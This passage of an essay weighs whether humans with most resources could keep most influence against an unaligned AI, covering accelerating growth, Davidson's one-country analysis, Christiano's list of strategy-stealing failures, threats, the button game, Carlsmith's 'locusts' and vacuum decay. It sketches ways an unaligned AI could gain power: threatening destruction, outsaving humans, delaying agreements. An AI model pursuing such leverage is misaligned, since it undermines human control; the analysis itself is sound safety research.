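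The model also assumes that neither side has private knowledge of X. An AI that could predict the sun's colour would buy only the right panels, and people who had copied the proportions it used before the discovery would fall behind. Both sides must also be able to get equally good results from equal resources. Finally, the prize must be fixed. One reader of *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* doubts that this is true of space, since rivals could waste resources in a rush to settle it or destroy them in a war.

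### When a lead grows by itself

Taylor's players choose once, but people and companies reinvest what they earn, so the long-run split depends on whether large holdings grow faster than small ones. If both sides grow at the same percentage rate, their shares stay the same. For example, if one side has 60 units and the other has 40, doubling both gives 120 and 80, which is still a 60-40 split.

Now suppose that growth speeds up with size. A simple version is

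dx/dt = c × x²

where x is a side's holdings, t is time and c is a constant. A side that is twice as big adds four times as much in the same short period, so it grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If the side starts with x₀, its holdings at time t are

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − c × x₀ × t)

If the split starts at the same 60 to 40, then when ct reaches 1/80 the larger side has 60 / (1 − 60/80) = 240 and the smaller has 40 / (1 − 40/80) = 80. The split is now 75 to 25, although neither side has taken anything from the other. When ct reaches 1/61, the larger side has 3,660 and the smaller about 116, so the larger side has 97% of the total.

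At time 1/60 the formula gives the larger side infinite holdings, so real growth would have to slow down before then. The longer growth keeps accelerating, the more unequal the split becomes, even if the initial lead is very small. Starting from 51 to 49, the leader would have almost 98% of the total by the time its holdings had grown a thousandfold.

If large holdings instead grow more slowly in percentage terms than small ones, the gap closes. An AI that started with 1% would then gain on humans even if it were no more capable than they are. So the assumption that a 90% share stays at 90% requires both equal ability and growth that favours neither large nor small holdings.

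### How one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether accelerating growth could let the leading country in AI come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the analysis. Davidson calls it speculative and deliberately leaves out military force.

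Today a country can't simply use its output to make more workers. Once AI and robots can do nearly everything that people do, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output for building still more. Davidson expects growth to speed up as a result, although he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate it significantly.

Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which is again a 60 to 40 split. At a growth rate of 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If the rival follows the same path, it will always be 14 years behind, but the ratio between their economies will rise as growth speeds up. Once both economies are doubling every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large as its rival and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

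That result ignores trade. Countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc, so the US, with about 25% of world output, couldn't outgrow the other 75% by cutting itself off. The other countries would keep trading with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can expect to outgrow everyone else. By Davidson's count, the US and its main allies together already have slightly more than half.

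Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach the threshold alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The US now produces a quarter of world output, a ratio of 1 to 3 with other countries. If its output grew eightfold relative to theirs, the ratio would become 8 to 3, giving the US about 72% of the total. The same relative growth would raise China's share from about 20% to two thirds.

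Britain is a weaker precedent than the eightfold figure suggests. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) put the United Kingdom's share of world output at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700 and 9.0% in 1870. Much of the rise came before the Industrial Revolution, and the share only about tripled between 1700 and 1870. If US output tripled relative to everyone else's, the US would have almost exactly half of the total, so it might or might not cross the threshold. Maddison warns that the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture. Britain's lead also faded, and its share was back down to 3.2% by 2001.

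Even a country with more than half of world output would find it hard to stop trading, because no country can make advanced computer chips by itself without a large drop in productivity. Davidson thinks such a country might still accept the drop. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and it could then outgrow the others. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

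Davidson thinks copying is the best reason to doubt that one country would pull away. A leader has to invent new technology, while others can buy a product, take it apart and learn how it works. Even news that a method works can help them. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer a question. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build.

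Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread their technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the US, so a US company could earn a great deal by having its AI show a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and the machines they went on to build, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many sales that were profitable for its own companies.

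Davidson can imagine a government making that effort if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the country, or if the US and its allies set out to leave authoritarian countries behind. He is unsure whether the effort would succeed, or whether a US-led bloc would ever produce more than 90% of world output.

Copying protects lagging countries only if they can copy about as fast as the leader invents. Suppose AI let the leader make technical progress at 100 times the normal speed. A six-month lead would then equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and human engineers who spent a year taking a new machine apart would understand it only after it was obsolete. Countries with AI nearly as good as the leader's could keep up much better, because it would speed up their copying too. The leader's willingness to sell its best AI might therefore matter more than how well it guards any particular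 invention.

A bloc that outgrew its rivals could also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Next, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to form the first bloc. But a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

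A country that outgrew others also wouldn't necessarily control them. The US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the US can't tell Russia what to do, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons.

### First claims on space

Growth can't accelerate forever. Once the leading country reaches the limits of technology, it stops pulling away and others can begin to catch up, as they did with Britain. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources that nobody owns yet, the largest of which are in space.

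A group that controlled all of Earth but nothing beyond it would have less than a billionth of the solar system's energy, because so little sunlight reaches Earth. Whoever controlled the rest could go on to claim most of what lies beyond the solar system. On that scale, the way Earth is divided today matters mainly because it gives some people an advantage in reaching space.

It is uncertain how much of an advantage a leading country would gain from expanding into space. If each country can claim new resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system. Its share stays the same, but other countries can no longer catch up just by copying its technology. If the first to arrive can take everything, a country with 60% of output might get more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries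 would have good reason to resist, though the leader might reassure them by credibly promising never to infringe their sovereignty.

A country can have a much larger lead in access to space than in output. The US produces only about a quarter of world output. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that Stephen Winchell, the director of the US military research agency DARPA, put the US share of all mass launched into orbit at roughly 90% and expected new rockets to raise it above 99% for a limited time. But launching satellites into Earth orbit is very different from capturing a large part of the sun's energy, and others may have caught up long before anyone can do that.

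### Who holds the part that grows

All of this could help humans. Suppose they and their aligned AI systems hold 90 units of resources, work as one economy and don't trade with an unaligned AI that holds the other ten. Under the accelerating formula, by the time their resources have grown tenfold to 900 units, the unaligned AI has about 11. Their share has risen from 90% to almost 99%, so they would hold more than the 90% Christiano hopes to keep.

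However, humans need to work together if their separate economies are smaller than the AI's. If the same 90 units belong to nine separate economies of ten units each, all nine grow as fast as the AI, and humans keep 90%, as Taylor's nine teams do. If they belong to 30 economies of three units each, the AI, with ten units, is larger than any of them. By the time it has grown 21-fold, each small economy has grown only from 3 units to 4.2. Humans together then have 126 units against the AI's 210, so their share has fallen to 37.5%. Trade among the small economies could prevent this by letting them grow as a single economy.

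Humans' later share depends on what they own as well as how much. For example, 85 of their 90 units might be land and houses and only five factories and computers, while all ten of the AI's units are factories and computers. If factories and computers multiply a hundredfold and everything else stays the same, humans end up with 585 units and the AI with 1,000. Their share drops from 90% to 37% even though their factories and computers have grown as fast as the AI's. Rising land prices could make up much of the difference, but only while the AI needs land on Earth, and an AI that can build on asteroids has less reason to pay for it.

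The holder of a tiny share can also overtake everyone else if its capital grows fast enough. Davidson considers a company that has the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machinery, buildings and other physical capital, about a quarter of 1% of the total, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, after nine months it has $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If doubling takes a year, it has only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson first guessed that doubling would take about a year, but later decided that much faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because AI might improve a great deal before rivals caught up. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, not least because governments would have strong reasons to intervene. An unaligned AI with the same machines would face similar obstacles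 if people recognised the danger in time.

The simplest defence would be for humans to stop trading with an AI while they still held most of the world's output. That would be hard because each human company that bought better machines from the AI would profit, while humans as a whole would lose influence. A country would find it hard to keep its technology to itself for the same reason. Stopping trade would also give up the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope trade would bring. A less drastic option is to trade on terms that keep both sides' shares constant, which Davidson thinks countries would find a natural way to split the gains. Humans could insist on such terms only while the AI still needed something from them.

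If the AI's share is likely to rise, humans would do better to agree early on how to divide the resources of space, while they still hold 90% of the influence. They could decide much later what to do with their part. An AI that expected to hold half of the influence within a few years would have a strong reason to delay the agreement.

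## How a minority can gain more than its share

An unaligned AI could gain on humans even if it were no more capable than they are and grew no faster, because its aims might leave it freer to threaten, gamble or save. In his 2019 post, Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and says roughly how much each one worries him.

| Possible failure | What could help the minority | How serious Christiano thinks it is |
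|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build smart AI but can't make it pursue human aims | The most important of the eleven |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | Not a great worry |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions serve easily measured aims better | A real problem, but a smaller one than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | Humans need to stay alive | A big extra liability, though extreme defences would almost certainly be unnecessary |
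| Persuasion as fragility | Whoever manipulates a person also redirects that person's AI | Possibly worse than physical fragility |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue for | More important than either kind of fragility |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can make threats that a majority can't | No strong view, but it could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some agents don't mind risking the world | Probably not a big deal |
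| Coordination | Agents with simple aims can join forces more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Civilisations may have influence in very strange ways | Unlikely to matter much |
| Other preferences | Humans spend much of what they have on the present | A one-time advantage for the AI |

In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden traces most of these failures to a few causes. Some aims are easier to pursue than others, people want many things besides influence over the distant future, and real contests don't have the fixed prize that Taylor's proof requires.

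Christiano leaves out value drift and simulations. He isn't very worried about drift, because today's values are already the result of many generations replacing one another. He is more worried about unprecedented changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want. He sees no obvious reason why simulations would favour unaligned AI.

### Aims that are easier to pursue

Institutions, like the AI in Hubinger's example, may serve easily measured aims such as profit better than they serve other aims. If large organisations work best when they pursue short-term measures, people whose aims fit those measures will gain influence relative to everyone else. Christiano thinks institutions are still considerably weaker than humans in the relevant sense, and he is somewhat optimistic that similar principles will help people align both institutions and AIs.

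Simple aims also make alliances easier. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples could jointly build a successor that makes equal numbers of both. Humans who want to decide on their aims later can't build those aims into a successor now, so they need an institution they all trust to manage their shared resources in the meantime. If the AIs form one efficient coalition with 1% of the resources, and humans fail to form 99 equally efficient ones with the rest, humans can no longer count on 99% of the influence.

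Christiano thinks people have tolerable solutions. They could divide the proceeds of a joint venture and negotiate later about how to use them. They could also hold a lottery for the whole sum and, before anyone knew who had won, bargain over what the winner would do with it.

### Fragile bodies and persuadable minds

An AI that serves a particular person has to keep that person alive. A paperclip maximiser can store its aim in as many places as it likes, so it could threaten to release an engineered plague without fearing the same threat in return. Humans might be able to make threats too, because AI depends on power stations, data centres and chip factories. Christiano leaves open whether this dependence is a greater liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems.

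In an emergency, people could put some humans into cold storage and revive them later. He thinks this would work, but he also thinks most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was necessary.

If an AI does whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing that person's mind and may not have to kill anyone. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. But many who would agree to live in a bunker might refuse to lose contact with their friends, so Christiano thinks this kind of attack could be harder to defend against than a physical one.

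Some values may also spread more easily than others, even with no AI involved. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to adopt subtler values. If such an ideology converted 1% of the remaining holdouts every year, it would have half the population after 69 years. People with subtler values couldn't copy the strategy, because it works only for values that are easy to spread. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and Christiano doesn't count every such change as a loss.

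### Spending on the present

Most people spend most of what they have on their own lives and families, while an AI might care only about the distant future. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and humans have 99. If the AI devotes all of its resources to long-term influence and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI puts in 1 unit and humans put in 9.9. The AI then has 1 / 10.9, or about 9%, of the long-term influence.

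The effect is much worse if the AI starts with 10%. It then puts in 10 units against humans' 9 and ends up with more than half of the influence. People who would be content with a 90% share therefore can't rely on just owning 90% of the resources. They also have to devote enough of those resources to the future.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage because it doesn't otherwise change the contest, and he suggests that a majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could make humans lose much of the universe's potential value, if they would care more about the long term after reflection.

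If humans' spending slows their growth, the AI's advantage increases every year instead of staying a one-time gain. If both sides earn 5% a year, and the AI reinvests all of it while humans reinvest a tenth, the AI's resources grow by 5% a year and humans' by 0.5%. An AI that started with 1% of all resources would catch up in about 105 years.

In reply to Dai, Christiano said he was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If half of humanity stopped competing, an AI with 1% of the resources would have about 2% of those still being competed for, whereas it would have just over half of all resources if the same people gave it everything they owned.

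### Threats and gambles

In Taylor's model, nobody can destroy the prize. Christiano gives an example where some agents can: 99% of agents hold one set of values, 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything.

If the majority gives in, it keeps 50. If it refuses, it keeps 99 if the threat is a bluff and nothing if the threat is real. Let p be the chance that the threat is real. Giving in is better when

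50 > 99 × (1 − p), or p > 49.5%

The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it would lose 99 by destroying the world, while the minority would lose only 1. The minority's threat would be even more credible if the minority didn't care whether the world survived.

The majority might deter such threats by convincing everyone that it would never give in. But if someone made a real threat anyway, the majority would lose everything by refusing. Giving in would also hurt the majority in the long term, because other small groups would learn that threats work. If a second group then demanded half of the majority's remaining 50, the majority would have only 25 left.

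A small group can also gain from risks that a large one would never take, even if both dislike destruction equally. Suppose a technology doubles its user's resources but has a 10% chance of destroying the world. If the group with 1 unit uses it and survives, its share rises from 1% to about 2%, so using it raises the group's expected share from 1% to about 1.8%. If the group with 99 units uses it, its share rises only to 99.5% if it survives, so its expected share falls from 99% to about 89.5%.

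Christiano doubts that recklessness is a big problem, because people who try to kill everyone are more likely to do so than people who are merely careless. He says this depends on which technologies exist.

Finnveden points out that small groups also have a less obvious advantage, because they can leave large groups to fund safety. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 units, and spending 5 units would make its destruction one percentage point less likely. The expected benefit is 10 units. A group with 90% of the future would gain 9 of these, so it spends the 5 units. A group with 10% would gain only 1, so it leaves the spending to others and invests its own 5 units in growth.

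A minority that could eliminate its opponents wouldn't need to bargain. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a gunfighter who plans to copy his rival's strategy of shooting first, but is shot before he can. The commenter thought a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory, because current technology heavily favours attackers. Another reader replied that humans need only an equally good strategy, not a copy of each move. Here that would mean striking the hidden group first, which humans can't do unless they know it exists.

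### Dai's button game

Dai devised a game in which one of two equally strong players gives up without a fight. At most one can win, and they feel differently about losing.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would rather win, but thinks a victory for B is much better than ruin. B sees no difference between A's victory and ruin.

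Player A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass the button to player B. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B has the same options, and pressing the button gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

A's best move depends on what B would do. B will press if it gets the chance, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing.

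A can predict that B will press if A passes. B would then have a 60% chance of winning, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once.

B gets everything, although nobody has pressed the button or made a threat. No alternative would be better for both players, so the outcome isn't wasteful. A loses because it cares whether the world survives even if B wins, and it can't become as indifferent as B without changing what it wants.

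A surrenders only if it values a victory for B at more than 1.8, or 60% of the value of its own victory. Christiano's guess for unaligned AIs is about 25%, or 0.75 on this scale, so humans in A's position who agreed with him would press the button and accept a 40% chance of ruin. The game is therefore a better description of a contest between two human governments that find each other tolerable than of one against a paperclip maximiser, which humans would be more likely to fight.

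Ryan Greenblatt thinks the danger is limited because, if people had almost completely solved alignment, those who care mainly about long-run resources would be competing for a nearly fixed prize, with a few notable exceptions. Dai answered that even the possibility of a destructive war helps whoever is more willing to risk it. Even if negotiation were easy, the more cautious side would still get the worse deal.

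### Competition that good values lose

In a talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith separated two dangers that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries might both build huge arsenals when each would prefer that both built small ones. Everyone wants to stop competing, so a credible agreement can fix the problem, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. In the second, competition puts good values at a disadvantage, and an agreement may be impossible because the winners don't want to stop.

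A simple model that Dai used in the exchange with Greenblatt shows the first danger. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to use up in the race, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they spend. If player A spends a and player B spends b, then A ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

When both choose their best reply to each other, each spends 0.25 of a galaxy on racing. They split the second galaxy equally, as they would have without racing, but each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of a full one. Both would gain by agreeing not to race.

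Now suppose B wants only to expand, and so spends its entire 0.5. A's best reply is to spend about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with about 0.59 of a galaxy in total. A could protect its share of the new territory by matching B and winning half, but it would use up everything it owned and have only 0.5 of a galaxy left for anything it values.

Carlsmith calls agents like B "locusts". They value growth and the consumption of resources as ends in themselves. A paperclip maximiser wants resources to make paperclips, so it might agree to a truce to avoid wasting them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it wouldn't regret the loss.

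Carlsmith concedes that he is cheating a little by picking the rival values himself. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over good ones, but those values may never arise. In his less exotic examples, people refuse to lie or steal but their rivals are willing to, or the most competitive political system turns out to be a tyranny. Agents that never stop to ask whether they are doing wrong can act while others are still thinking. Competition could also turn ordinary agents into locusts, if those that come to value power for its own sake keep winning.

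A universe of locusts might still be worth something. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems to keep winning, so they would probably be highly intelligent, but nobody knows whether such intelligence comes with consciousness. Carlsmith compares this future to wild nature, which some people think is wonderful and others think is full of suffering. He still finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be really bad.

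### Whether defenders have the advantage in space

How much locusts could take depends partly on whether those who reach resources first can easily defend them. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that they could. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, so a settler who used a small fraction of a star system's resources for defence could force them to use far more. On this estimate, leaving locusts entirely alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation.

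Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about war in space. A commenter accepts that the most efficient structures might be easy targets, because something built around a whole star can't dodge. Defenders also have few places to hide in open space, where attackers can see them clearly.

The 20% figure assumes that locusts would destroy everything if attackers had the advantage and nothing if defenders did. But strong defences protect only what somebody already holds. If a galaxy is easy to keep, getting there first is more valuable, and the commenter listed a race to launch probes as a separate danger. People who wanted to reflect before settling space could find that others had already claimed it.

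Greenblatt suspects that such a race would waste little, since a tiny fraction of available resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. This has some support from relativity. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 9 million years before one travelling at 99%, but would need about 3.5 times the energy. Raising the speed to 99.99% would more than triple the energy again but save only another 900,000 years.

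Dai replied that a racer could send more ships rather than faster ones, and could include warships. If ships can't cross the universe in one journey, each newly settled galaxy would also become the starting point for another race. Greenblatt's argument therefore works best if probes can travel directly to distant galaxies and a few of them are enough to secure a claim.

### A weapon that could destroy everything

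Defences would be useless against vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hill. If a small region fell to a lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts on whether this could happen and whether technology could trigger it.

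*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics of vacuum decay, estimates about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. One method would use Higgs bosons, particles linked to the field that gives other particles mass. It would take less than a kilojoule of energy, which is about enough to lift an adult a metre and a half. But a huge number of Higgs bosons would have to converge on a tiny region in a precise pattern, and nobody knows how to arrange that.

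The essay gives about a 10% chance that methods using the Higgs field could trigger vacuum decay, and a 16% chance for methods that depend on the unknown physics of quantum gravity. Both figures rest heavily on personal judgement, and triggering decay with only the solar system's resources looks very unlikely. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that some agents in the universe could trigger it at around 40%.

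If vacuum decay is possible, even a group with one galaxy in 4 billion could make the threat from Christiano's example. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the survey, suggests that someone might prepare it as a defence or as a threat to gain supremacy. Others might trigger it by accident during research.

Even if offenders were very rare, someone would probably trigger decay. If each of the 4 billion reachable galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a person, the chance that nobody triggered it would be about 2%. In the essay's model, the expansion of the universe can save galaxies on the outer edge of settlement if the settlers who reach them travel almost as fast as light. With slower settlers, the destruction reaches nearly everyone.

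### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

A majority doesn't need to copy a strategy if it can prevent anyone from using it. With 99% of the resources, humans and their aligned AIs could disarm a group that threatened to destroy the world, tax an AI that saved everything it earned, and forbid anyone to create locusts. Prevention is the main reply to the failures on Christiano's list, but it does little about the first, because people who can't align AI have no reliable way to enforce the rules.

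Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of such restraint, at least against locust-like values. The rules might limit space settlement, population growth, technical progress or the build-up of weapons. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. A government strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could also stop all the harmless ones, and with no rival left to expose its mistakes, it might become totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant.

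Suppose competition without any rules loses 20% of the future to locusts, and a perfect enforcer would prevent this but has a probability t of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. The enforcer is worth having only if t is below 20%. Now suppose there is also a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered, and that someone would eventually trigger it if so. A future without rules is then worth only 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of its full value, so the enforcer is worth having if t is below 40%, or below 25% if it prevents only half of these losses.

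These figures come from multiplying one guess by another, but they show that the case for strict enforcement depends more on how likely a catastrophic threat is than on how unpleasant competition would be. Narrow rules would carry less risk of tyranny. One member of Carlsmith's audience compared his conclusion to how liberal democracies place targeted limits on capitalism without abolishing markets, and Carlsmith largely agreed. A ban on experiments that could trigger vacuum decay might leave people free in nearly every other way. General limits on growth would be much more intrusive, and they could leave a civilisation helpless if it ever met locusts from elsewhere, though Carlsmith guesses that nobody else is within reach.

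Even a narrow ban would be hard to enforce across a galaxy. A government 1,000 light-years away would learn of an illegal experiment 1,000 years after it began, and inspectors would need at least another 1,000 years to arrive. The enforcer would therefore have to travel with the settlers. For example, every ship might carry an AI system that nobody on board could switch off. Whoever wrote that system's rules would have power over every settled world, so a minority that changed the rules before the ships left could gain far more than it could by racing or making threats.

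Enforcement would also leave neither side with complete control over its own share of the universe. An agreement that gave humans 90% and an unaligned AI 10%, and let each do as it liked in its own part, would offer no protection against vacuum decay or a fleet of locusts. Each side would therefore have to accept inspections by an authority that the other could trust. They would need to settle the rules before the first ships left, because nobody can recall a fleet travelling at close to the speed of light.

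## Whether value rises in proportion to the share

Suppose humans and an unaligned AI agree to divide the universe, with 90% going to humans and 10% to the AI, and the agreement holds forever. Humans then have 90% of the influence, but how much of the attainable value this secures depends on what makes a future good and on what the AI does with its 10%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define "90% of the value" exactly. A future is worth 90% of the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who would turn down that gamble for the certain future values that future at more than 90%. The definition doesn't involve resources, so people who disagree about how much size matters can still use the same scale.

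The table applies this scale to three human shares (s). A negative number means the future is worse than extinction.

| Assumptions | Formula | s = 90% | s = 50% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value is linear and the AI's part is worth nothing | s | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Value is bounded and the AI's part is worth nothing | tanh(4s) | 99.9% | 96% | 38% |
| Value is linear and the AI does as much harm per unit as humans do good | s − (1 − s) | 80% | 0% | −80% |
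| The same, but the harm is ten times as intense | s − 10 × (1 − s) | −10% | −450% | −890% |
| The best uses are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, and humans devote 1% of their share to them | about 0.011 × s | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A 90% share of influence over the future yields 90% of the value only if value rises in proportion to the share, the AI's part is worth nothing, and humans use their own part as well as possible.

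### Every galaxy counts the same

On a linear view, each part of the universe adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. This view is appealing because it is hard to see why a happy civilisation in one galaxy should be worth less if a billion other galaxies, which its people will never visit, also contain happy civilisations.

Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humans could affect, five times the figure used so far. If value rises in proportion to the share, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the attainable value. Most people find this hard to accept when they picture such a society in detail. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't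 harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this utopia, confined to one solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, with 10²² star systems within reach, the gamble would be worth about 10¹⁷ times as much as the utopia. People who hold this view can still refuse the gamble if they also accept a moral rule against reckless bets. But they have to say that the gamble is worth more, and many people find that absurd in itself.

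### A ceiling on how good things can get

Bounded views avoid this by putting a ceiling on value. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate them with the function tanh(4s), where s is humans' share of the universe. The function rises almost in a straight line at first, then flattens out just below 1. The 4 is arbitrary and determines how soon the curve flattens. At 4, half of the universe gives humans 96% of the maximum value, and the last tenth adds almost nothing.

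A ceiling on value also keeps tiny chances of huge prizes from dominating people's decisions. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and doubles the prize with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so anyone who values prizes linearly should pay any price for a ticket, even though most players win very little. If value has a ceiling, the ticket is worth only a limited amount.

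However, a ceiling isn't enough to make a tiny share acceptable. If value follows tanh(4s), one galaxy out of 4 billion yields only a billionth of the maximum. For one galaxy to yield 96%, the coefficient would have to be 8 billion instead of 4. For one star system out of 10²² to yield 80%, the coefficient would have to be about 10²², and then it would hardly matter whether humans held a galaxy, a tenth of the universe or all of it. So someone content with half the universe and someone content with a galaxy can agree that value is bounded and still disagree about almost every division in between.

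The ceiling can't be too low either. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if the world were already close to it, people would have little reason to care about the long-term future's huge potential.

What the ceiling applies to also matters. The most natural version limits the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations far beyond human reach. Suppose total value is x / (1 + x), where x counts everything good and one unit is the most that humans could add. If nobody else exists, humans who use half of their potential get two thirds of the value they could have added. If other civilisations have already contributed 1,000 units, humans who use half get 50.02% of the value they could have added. Any small stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so when there is already much more value elsewhere than humans could add, this view is in practice almost the same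 as a linear one.

Another odd implication is that the right choice today could depend on how happy ancient Egyptians were, or how happy aliens are whom nobody will ever meet. Both problems disappear if the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes. But this view can imply that one option is better than another even when, for every possible level of value, the second gives the universe a better chance of reaching it. That is hard to defend for anyone who cares how good the universe is, regardless of who made it good.

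### Harm done with the rest

So far the AI's part has been worth nothing, as it roughly would be if the AI filled it with paperclips. An AI could also fill it with suffering, perhaps by running huge numbers of digital workers whose welfare it ignored, or because someone built it to be cruel. If each unit of its resources does h times as much harm as a unit of human resources does good, the value of the future is

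s − h × (1 − s)

and the future is better than extinction only if s is greater than h / (1 + h). If h is 1, humans need more than half of the universe. If h is 10, they need more than 91%, so a 90% share isn't quite enough, however well humans live on it.

Some harm may deserve more weight than an equal amount of good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that, given uncertainty about ethics, bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. At a weight of 4, an AI that used its whole tenth to cause suffering would reduce the value of a 90% share to 50%.

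An AI would be unlikely to use everything it had in this way. MacAskill and Assadi expect some future agents to try to do as much good as possible, and a much smaller number to do as much harm as possible. If 1% of the AI's tenth caused suffering at ten times the intensity, and the rest was worth nothing, a 90% share would still be worth 89%. On a linear view, a little cruelty therefore reduces the total only slightly, and the main danger is an AI that causes suffering on a large scale.

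If goodness has a low ceiling, even a little cruelty becomes much more serious, because it is hard to believe that badness has a ceiling too. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which the resources of the whole solar system support beings who live very long lives in agony. Suppose a new technology might painlessly end civilisation before this begins, but might instead make the hell ten times larger. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. If badness had a ceiling and the original hell was already close to it, the technology would be worth using even with a 90% chance of the larger hell, because the extra victims would hardly count.

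But limiting how good the future can be, without limiting how bad it can be, also has a strange consequence. Suppose common-sense utopia in a single solar system is close to the best possible future. The worst possible future would use all 10²² star systems for suffering, so it would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of the worst future would then outweigh the value of the best one, and extinction would be the safer choice. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt the low ceiling on good. Someone who still accepts the ceiling could accept the conclusion about extinction too, but would then have no reason to be content with any human share while an AI held the rest.

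People who believe in a ceiling also have to decide when to apply it. They can apply it to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or they can subtract first and apply it to what remains. Take the 90–10 division again, with an AI that does as much harm per unit as humans do good, and give both good and bad the same curve:

separately: tanh(3.6) − tanh(0.4) = 0.62

jointly: tanh(3.6 − 0.4) = 0.997

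Under the separate method, the AI's tenth is a serious loss, because the first units of harm count the most. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this method more natural, but it gives extreme results when the ceiling on value is low. If one good solar system is enough to reach half of the maximum, one bad solar system takes half away, even if the other 10²² are perfect. For scale, the world's wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent.

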